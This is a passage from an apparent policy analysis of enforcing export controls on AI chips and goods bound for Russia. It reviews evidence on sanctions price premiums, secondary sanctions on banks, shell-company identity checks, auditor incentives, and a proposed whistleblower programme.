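Nearly all the studies find that Russia paid more, but they measure different things. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that prices of banned goods rose, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. The Moscow Times (2025) reported the figures for China and Türkiye. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), the second edition of the KSE report, added prices for the 50 types of priority goods.

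| Goods sold to Russia | Compared with | Price difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods direct from the EU and Britain | Earlier trend and sales elsewhere | 11% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Western brands by any route | Neutral brands of the same product | About 25% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Banned goods from Türkiye | Its other exports | 25–55% higher | The Moscow Times |
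| All goods from Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic | Earlier trend and sales elsewhere | About 70% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Controlled goods from China | 2021 prices | 87% higher, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere | The Moscow Times |
| Priority goods from China, 2025 | What China's other customers paid | About 300% higher | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

The 300 percent figure means that Russia paid China four times as much as other buyers did. Part of that premium existed before the war, and Russian factories may buy better versions of the same product. The estimate also depends on how the researchers average different goods and treat extreme values. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the price that all importers pay all exporters was below 50 percent for most of the war.

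A markup can limit how much a buyer gets even when the goods keep arriving. The value of Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 percent between 2021 and 2024, but the number of bearings fell by 13 percent, so the average price doubled. The dollar value of trade can therefore rise even when a control is reducing supply. But a high markup does not always reduce imports. Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose above their pre-war level despite a markup of about 300 percent, because a government at war will pay a great deal for what it needs most.

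Chinese law does not forbid selling these goods to Russia, so the premium can't reflect a fear of prosecution in China. Some of it may compensate sellers for the risk of American sanctions. The rest is a scarcity rent, which sellers have the market power to charge because Russia has few alternatives. Black-market chip prices include the same kind of rent, which makes them harder to interpret.

### The order of December 2023

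On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks that serve Russia's military industry with secondary sanctions. The US Treasury can freeze such a bank's American assets or restrict the accounts at American banks that it needs to make dollar payments. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, the bank's transactions need no connection to the United States. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the order covers banks that took part "knowingly or unknowingly", which is strict liability in the theory of gatekeepers.

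Banks reacted within weeks, and by February 2024 payment problems had hit Russia's trade with Türkiye, India, the UAE and China (Cyprus Mail, *Turkish-Russian trade hit by fresh US sanctions threat*, 2024). In January, Türkiye's exports to Russia were 48.8 percent lower than a year earlier for electronics and electrical equipment, and 23.9 percent lower for machinery (bne IntelliNews, *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*).

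China's exports to Russia fell by nearly 16 percent in March 2024 compared with a year earlier, the first drop since the start of the war. An anonymous Russian source told The Moscow Times (2024) that banks had returned about 80 percent of payments to China at the end of that month. BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, cited press reports that many Chinese banks, including the giant ICBC, had stopped accepting Russian payments even in yuan.

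India is the most striking case. Russia's monthly imports of one group of priority electronics from India rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat. By September monthly imports had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues think the fall illustrates the power of secondary sanctions. The timing supports them, although imports peaked after the letter, and India and Russia were also trying to balance their trade.

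### How long the pressure lasted

Total trade fell less than the early reports suggested. In the first eight months of 2024, Russia's imports were about 8 percent lower by value than a year earlier (OSW, *Russia's weak spot*, 2024). Astrov attributes the decline largely to payment difficulties, since domestic demand was strong. Türkiye's sales to Russia recovered from $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $2.3 billion in the third, still below the $2.6 billion of a year earlier (Re: Russia, 2024).

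China's total exports to Russia fell again in the first half of 2025, by 9 percent, but car sales had halved after Russia raised its fees on imported cars. Excluding vehicles, exports rose by 4 percent, according to BOFIT's *While China's car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025). The payment squeeze therefore seems to have had most of its effect in the first half of 2024 and to have weakened within about a year.

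The main workaround was to use banks that had no other international business to lose. BOFIT reports that small Chinese banks of this kind gained market share as the large ones left. When the Bank of China's Russian unit stopped dealing with sanctioned Russian banks in June 2024, experts expected payments to move to opaque intermediaries and fraud to increase (The Moscow Times, 2024).

The banks split in this way because they differ in how much they would lose without access to dollars. Suppose a large bank earns $20 million a year from Russian payments, and access to dollars is worth $10 billion to it. It should give up the Russian business if it thinks the chance of losing that access is more than 0.2 percent a year. A regional bank that never uses dollars would lose little if the Treasury cut it off, so even a certain cutoff would hardly deter it. Such a bank is judgment-proof even if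 it is solvent, because the United States cannot reach any of its wealth.

Re: Russia puts the transaction costs of the workarounds at around 4 to 5 percent. That may explain why Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China after the order, since an extra 5 percent would be hard to see in such noisy prices. A cost of that size would also do little to deter chip smugglers. For the $55 million order of 100 B300 servers, a 5 percent payment cost is $2.75 million, compared with a gain of $45 million at April 2026 prices.

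### Banks after large penalties

The threat was credible partly because the United States had already punished a large foreign bank. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, pleaded guilty to moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It agreed to pay almost $9 billion, about the value of the illegal transactions, and lost the right to clear certain dollar payments for a year.

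This penalty was half the civil maximum in export law, measured as a multiple of the transactions' value. But a bank earns a small fee on each payment, while a smuggler earns the whole markup. If a bank's fee is 1 percent and the penalty equals the sum transferred, violations stop being profitable once the detection rate exceeds about 1 percent. Even weak enforcement can therefore deter a solvent bank.

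Antoine Berthou of the Banque de France found that French firms whose banks had more reason to fear American enforcement became less likely to invoice exports to Russia in dollars after the 2014 sanctions (reported in Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov). This suggests that banks took the risk seriously. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of the BNP Paribas penalty, because the sanctions over Crimea came in the same year. The change of currency may also have moved the trade beyond American jurisdiction without ending it.

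Trade routed through Armenia and Central Asia gives some evidence that bank checks stop goods as well. Exporters sell some products mainly on letters of credit, in which banks on both sides guarantee payment and check the customer. Exports of banned goods to the three countries rose much less among these products than among products that rarely need such financing. The two groups may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if banks refused suspicious deals.

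Banks can also shift business within their own group. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) used regulatory data on German banks' lending in countries under financial sanctions. Banks in Germany lent less there, but their affiliates abroad lent more. Some of these affiliates were in countries that had not imposed the sanctions, and others were in countries that had imposed them but had weak institutions and weak policies against crime.

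An earlier version, *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (2018), covered eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015 and found that banks in Germany cut their positions by 38 percent. The average affiliate abroad did not change its lending, and lending rose only at affiliates in places with low financial standards. These effects were stronger when only the EU had imposed the sanctions than when the whole UN had. *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows* (Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2017) found the same weakness in EU-only sanctions, under which money flows to the target's main trading partners increased.

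These findings support holding a parent company responsible for its foreign affiliates, at least where it controls them. A server maker's head office may refuse a suspicious buyer while its subsidiary in a transit country accepts the order.

### Lawful customers who lost their bank

A bank that faces a huge penalty and earns a small fee will also refuse lawful business. Specialists call this over-compliance, or de-risking. Hughes Hubbard's *The U.S. Government Significantly Ramps Up Authority to Impose Sanctions* (2023), published on the day of the 2023 order, told exporters to expect it.

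The results in Türkiye included losses that Washington had not sought. The order complicated Turkish payments for Russian crude, even though it did not target energy and the United States wanted Russian oil to keep flowing so that fuel prices would not jump in an election year. Türkiye's exports of fresh fruit and vegetables to Russia, which have no military use, were also 20.4 percent lower in January 2024 than a year earlier. Payment trouble is a plausible cause, though one month's exports can fall for many reasons.

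Iran is a clearer case, because the banks' own countries permitted the business. The EU stayed in the 2015 nuclear agreement after the United States withdrew, and European companies could still legally trade with Iran. They left anyway because they could not risk losing access to dollars. The EU set up a separate payment channel in early 2019, but it failed (KSE 2025).

Over-compliance can also outlast the rule that prompted it. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) notes that companies regularly keep restrictions in place after governments lift sanctions, so repealing a rule doesn't necessarily restore the trade. BIS has suspended or rescinded several chip rules, and a bank that dropped young data-centre firms in Malaysia because of one of those rules might not take the firms back.

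Over-compliance can be a benefit or a drawback, depending on a policy's aim. Governments that want to weaken Russia's whole economy may welcome it. Chip rules have a narrower aim, since the United States wants lawful buyers in Southeast Asia to keep buying American chips. A threat that made banks refuse every new data-centre company there would work against that aim.

### Listing companies that are easy to replace

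Governments also put named companies on lists like BIS's Entity List, but the evidence that this works against real businesses is mixed. The University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) reports that Russian firms listed by Western governments after 2014 suffered modest losses in revenue and employment, but that the harm was temporary because the firms reorganised their subsidiaries, changed suppliers or got help from the state. Egorov and colleagues cite an earlier study by their co-author Dzhamilya Nigmatulina, which found that listed firms even gained on average because of state subsidies.

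The owner of a listed front company can form another, and *Decision to leave* uses customs records to show how quickly new firms can appear. Before 2022, a Western brand usually had one dominant importer in Russia. Afterwards, many newly established firms began importing the same brands, often through traders in neutral countries, and the market became less concentrated. New combinations of brand, product and exporting country accounted for 23 percent of Western-brand imports by value.

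Many of these new firms may have been replacing official distributors whose Western suppliers had quit, rather than listed firms. Even so, their appearance shows that a shortage of companies did not limit the trade.

Listing front companies may still be worthwhile if officials do it quickly. Suppose an agency lists a front company after 12 months of trading, and its owner then needs three months to set up a replacement, about the time that new routes took to appear in 2022. The owner loses three months in every 15, or 20 percent of the trade. If the agency listed each company after three months, the owner would lose half. But an owner who always keeps a spare company ready, instead of waiting for the listing to set one up, would lose almost nothing, however fast the agency is.

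Banks are much harder to replace than front companies because they need a licence, capital and customers, and a new bank can't take over a listed one's dollar accounts in a week. Sanctions lists are therefore more useful against banks and other intermediaries that are hard to replace than against front companies.

### A war, a ban and enforcement at once

The Russian evidence comes from one country at war, where several things changed at once. The EU alone expanded its measures in ten waves after 23 February 2022, hundreds of companies withdrew from Russia voluntarily, and Russia needed more military components just as its access to them shrank. ESCP (2026), a European business school, points out that payment difficulties, reputation and uncertainty about the war may also have cut French exports to Russia, so the export bans may not explain the whole fall.

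Comparing German and Chinese versions of the same product can isolate the effect of Germany's ban, because any rise in demand caused by the war would affect both. But this method can't separate the effect of the ban from that of its enforcement, because the two began together. A 55 percent fall in banned imports might mean that customs officers caught many shipments, or that most European firms obeyed the law without anyone checking.

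The 2023 order changed how existing bans were enforced, so it comes closer to a test of enforcement alone. But it threatened banks everywhere at once, leaving no obvious unaffected group for comparison. The US Treasury said in February 2024 that the order was reducing the flow of money to Russia (The Kyiv Independent's *US Treasury says threat to sanction 3rd-country banks has impacted Russian funding* (2024)), but the Treasury had an interest in saying so. The collapse of payments in early 2024 is convincing evidence that the order frightened banks. Apart from the Indian episode, the evidence that it kept priority goods out of Russia is much weaker.

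All the trade studies also depend on customs declarations. They can detect a truck of engine parts that left Germany for Armenia and never arrived, because an exporter recorded the sale. If the mislabelled AI servers that Malaysian officers stopped in October 2026 had got through, they would have appeared as ordinary trade in such a study.

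## Experiments and programme evaluations

Researchers can separate the effect of a rule from the effect of enforcing it by randomly assigning who faces which kind of enforcement. The sanctions studies could not separate these effects. No published experiment has done this with chip smugglers. The closest experiments tested firms that sell shell companies, auditors of polluting factories, and students in a laboratory.

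### Asking for an anonymous company

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering, requires that the authorities be able to find out who really controls a company. This depends on whether incorporation agents, the firms that set up companies for clients, ask those clients for proof of identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do for *Global Shell Games* by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries.

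The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company and asked which identity documents they would need. In the basic version, the consultant lived in a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned other versions, which mentioned the FATF rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for confidentiality. In another version, the consultant came from a country associated with terrorism and worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some American agents received a version that mentioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

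Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of an official photo document), and 22 percent asked for no identification. Agents in rich countries were about three times as likely as agents in tax havens to offer a company without any identification. The table gives the main results as shares of all emails, including unanswered ones.

| Agents | Version of the email | Asked for no identification | Asked for certified identification | Did not reply |
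|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outside the US | Basic | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| | FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| | FATF rule and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| | Extra payment | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| | Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| US | Basic | 11.1% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| | FATF rule | 9.8% | 0.4% | 76.0% |
| | IRS enforcement | 7.6% | 0.4% | 79.9% |
| | Terrorism risk | 5.7% | 0.4% | 82.2% |

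Telling company-formation agents about the rule requiring customer identification made little difference, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they break it. The threat of FATF penalties did not significantly change how many offered a company without identification. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), which analysed 1,264 firms, even found that firms complied less when the email they received mentioned penalties.

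Mentioning the IRS cut offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, mostly because fewer agents replied. Among American agents who did reply, the share asking for no identification fell only from 41 to 38 percent. Most agents who never replied also ignored a later, harmless email, so silence usually had nothing to do with risk. But the IRS version was assigned at random, so the extra silence in that group was probably caution.

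The evidence on bribery is mixed. When the consultant offered extra money, agents were less likely to demand certified identification. They were also less likely to ask for no identification at all, though this difference was not statistically significant. Some agents may have seen the offer as a warning sign.

The results have held up only partly in later work. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that agents in tax havens responded to mentions of international law. When the team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, 10 percent of emails led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7 percent a decade earlier, and demands for certified identification had fallen from 9.7 to 5.6 percent (Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The two samples of agents differ, so the decline may not be real, but there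 is little sign that a decade of new ownership rules improved matters. Nobody checked what owners declared to Britain's public register of company owners, for example, and one entry was for a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". BIS's suspended affiliates rule would rely partly on ownership records of this quality.

A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, so a chip smuggler can easily replace one. But stricter identity checks might not stop many chip deals. The alleged front companies in the main American cases needed to look like plausible buyers, but they could be traced, and prosecutors have named the people behind them. Better identification would help investigators find an owner sooner, but an owner in China would remain out of reach.

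The experiment is more informative about intermediaries. American agents reacted to the IRS, which can audit them, while agents elsewhere largely ignored the FATF, an international body that can't. BIS is in a position like the IRS's when it deals with an American distributor, but closer to the FATF's when it deals with a small reseller in Southeast Asia.

### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients' fees. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them, often at a price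 below the cost of taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at half of the 473 plants required to have third-party audits in two industrial regions. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

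Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent did. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent, and plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the change came from better incentives rather than better auditors. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

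The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties, including plant closure, for extreme readings, so honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same economists later tested extra inspections by the regulator's own staff. Inspectors who chose their own targets visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits to those they expected to be dirtiest. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that these chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator's information was poor. BIS has less information than an environmental regulator, which knows where every factory is. It may not know that a buyer's warehouse is a sham until someone visits.

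Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes applying a similar idea to chips by requiring importers to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. Auditors would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS could make this a licence condition, or exempt audited exports from needing a licence. Grunewald, who co-authored the 2025 smuggling estimate, estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the price of the chips.

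In this proposal the importer hires the auditor, the same arrangement that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. BIS could penalize auditors who failed to carry out their plans, but Gujarat's auditors also faced penalties on paper. Repeating a random 20 percent of inspections would be a cheap remedy. Grunewald's figures imply 840 inspections a year at about $3,000 each, so the repeats would take 168 visits and cost about $500,000. BIS already makes about eleven times that many end-use checks a year. It could also assign the auditors itself and pay them from a fund to which all importers contribute.

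Staged inspections are a bigger threat to the estimate. If visits fall at random, a 95 percent chance of detection requires an average of about three visits to each chip's site in six months. Suppose dummy servers fool an auditor three times in four, as in the earlier example. The chance of detection falls to 53 percent if the result of each visit is independent, and to about 24 percent if the dummies at a site fool either every visitor or none. Auditors who closely examine randomly chosen servers should be harder to fool, and so much more useful, than auditors who only count boxes.

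Even an honest audit report may come too late. A regulator in Gujarat can shut down a factory after a bad report because the factory stays where it is, but servers can be moved before an auditor arrives. Audits would deter data centres and resellers that hope to buy again, but a company formed for a single order loses little if an auditor finds the servers gone. BIS could limit how many servers disappear this way by licensing a new buyer's servers in instalments and releasing each instalment only after an audit of the previous one. Audits tied to export licences would still miss servers that a front company buys inside the United States.

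### Watch lists in the laboratory

Harrington's theory that a watch list can increase compliance when fines are small is hard to test on real firms, because nobody observes violations by firms that escape inspection. Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested it on 114 students at Purdue University. In each round, a student either paid the cost of complying or violated the rule and risked a fine. Students in good standing faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Students on the watch list faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300.

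The experiment varied the cost of complying and the chance that passing an inspection would get a student off the list. The table shows how often students on the list violated the rule.

| Cost of complying | Chance of leaving the list after passing | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
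| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

The key test sets the cost of compliance at 200 and the chance of leaving the list after passing an inspection at 90 percent. The expected fine is only 150, so someone thinking about a single round would violate the rule. Students complied 63 percent of the time, which suggests that many wanted to return to good standing. They complied 51 percent of the time when passing an inspection was unlikely to get them off the list. The prospect of leaving the list therefore raised compliance, but by far less than the theory predicts.

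Students in good standing violated the rule most of the time unless complying was very cheap, as the theory predicts.

Students responded gradually to changes in profit instead of all switching at the point where violating became profitable. Cason and Gangadharan found that this pattern fits a model in which people make more mistakes when mistakes cost less, and that risk aversion does not help explain it. If smugglers behave similarly and the break-even detection rate is 41 percent, raising detection from 10 to 30 percent would deter some of them, and others would continue even at 50 percent. But the median student earned $12.75, and people risking millions of dollars may calculate more carefully.

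Students couldn't leave the list by starting again under a new name, so the result is relevant to server makers and other established exporters but not to shell companies. Field evidence for established firms is modest. A Canadian study cited by Cason and Gangadharan found that inspecting petroleum storage sites only slightly deterred later violations.

### Penalties, inspections and combinations

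Reviews of research on corporate crime cover more companies, though usually without random assignment. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) collected studies of new laws, inspections, punitive sanctions and non-punitive measures. The same team's follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and not in every kind of study. New laws and punitive sanctions had no significant effect by themselves.

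Combinations of measures had more consistent effects. Schell-Busey and colleagues point to responsive regulation, in which an agency begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company doesn't improve. John Braithwaite, the criminologist who proposed the idea, welcomed the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted the limits of the underlying studies. The 80 estimates are spread across four categories, an average of 20 each, so a real effect of sanctions could easily have gone undetected.

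Alm and Shimshack (2014) are more positive about traditional enforcement. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, they survey research on pollution, safety and tax and conclude that inspections and sanctions are an important deterrent to polluters, although deterrence can't explain all of their behaviour.

The corporate-crime reviews give little reason to expect that the bills to raise maximum export fines would deter many violations unless BIS also detects more of them. The reviews are weaker evidence about smugglers, because most of the companies they cover could pay a fine and were under the jurisdiction of the government that imposed it, unlike the Chinese buyers of smuggled servers.

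### Paying insiders to report

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that these payments exceeded $2.2 billion by mid-2025, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. In its largest example, three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money.

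These totals don't show how many of the cases the SEC would have brought without a tip, or whether the programme prevents violations. Grunewald calls its effect on violations "understudied", but reports that existing research suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. Listed companies are almost ideal for such a scheme because they have many employees, written accounts and enough money to pay large fines.

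The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme at BIS. The Senate version, listed on Congress Docket, would pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the fine that BIS collects. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and would have to open an investigation if it is. Foreigners could claim awards, but people on the main US sanctions and export lists could not. An employee whose employer retaliated could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

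The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 in April. The Senate bill was awaiting House action in late May (Congress Docket). No report of a House vote had appeared by early December.

The bill excludes most people who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work for the violator, unless they reported it internally at least 120 days earlier or meet another exception. This encourages companies to fix problems themselves. But the exclusion would also cover many employees of the proposed export auditors, who would be among the people most likely to find missing servers.

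### An award needs a fine that someone pays

If a solvent seller owed the maximum fine of $110 million for 100 diverted servers, a whistleblower would get between $11 million and $33 million. If the fine fell on a shell company with $1 million, the award would be at most $300,000, and if the owner had already emptied the company, there would be no award. The owner, who gained $45 million, could pay an employee more than $300,000 to keep quiet. Buying silence would cost a large seller much more. If four employees knew about the diversion and each could hope for $33 million, matching those awards would cost $132 million, more than the fine.

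Another gap in the award formula is that it counts only fines, although the bill's stated purpose includes rewarding information that leads to the forfeiture of property. If the same percentages applied to forfeitures, an informant in a case like Operation Gatekeeper, where authorities seized $50 million of chips and cash, could receive $5 million to $15 million. Under the formula as written, an informant whose tip led agents to the servers might receive nothing if the smugglers couldn't pay a fine.

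Counting forfeitures would avoid much of the judgment-proof problem, because the government would already hold the property. It would also reward early tips, since agents can seize servers only before they reach China.

The whistleblower programme would need money before its first successful case. Grunewald argued in 2025 that BIS's ordinary penalties, with a median of $13 million a year since 1996, would be enough to start it. But under the Senate's version, only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information would go into the fund. Until BIS collects such a fine, which may take years, it would have to pay the programme's expenses from its own budget. Its overstretched agents would also have to investigate the new reports.

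### Insiders outside the United States

Some insiders abroad will report smuggling even without a reward. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The brief also notes that the SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, but that BIS will find it hard to collect fines from small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that people there will have less reason to come forward if it can't.

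The bill would protect foreign whistleblowers less than it protects Americans. Only US courts would hear retaliation claims, which would be little help to a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose employer has no American assets. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, but BIS could require their names before paying an award. The owner of a front company with three employees might also guess who made an anonymous report.

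People outside the front company may be better candidates for whistleblowing. Data-centre staff know whether servers arrived, and a freight forwarder's clerk may notice that the shipping papers are wrong. Their employers often aren't the violators, so reporting is less likely to cost them their jobs. Under the Senate's formula, their award would still depend on what BIS could collect from the smuggler.

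The bill has no general exclusion for people who took part in the violation, so a helper who regrets a deal might claim an award, though prosecutors could still charge them. The award could attract the people who know most about organisers abroad, but only if they expect BIS to collect a substantial fine from someone. Insiders at the Chinese companies that receive the servers are the hardest to recruit, because BIS can collect little from their employers and no American court could protect them if they were identified.
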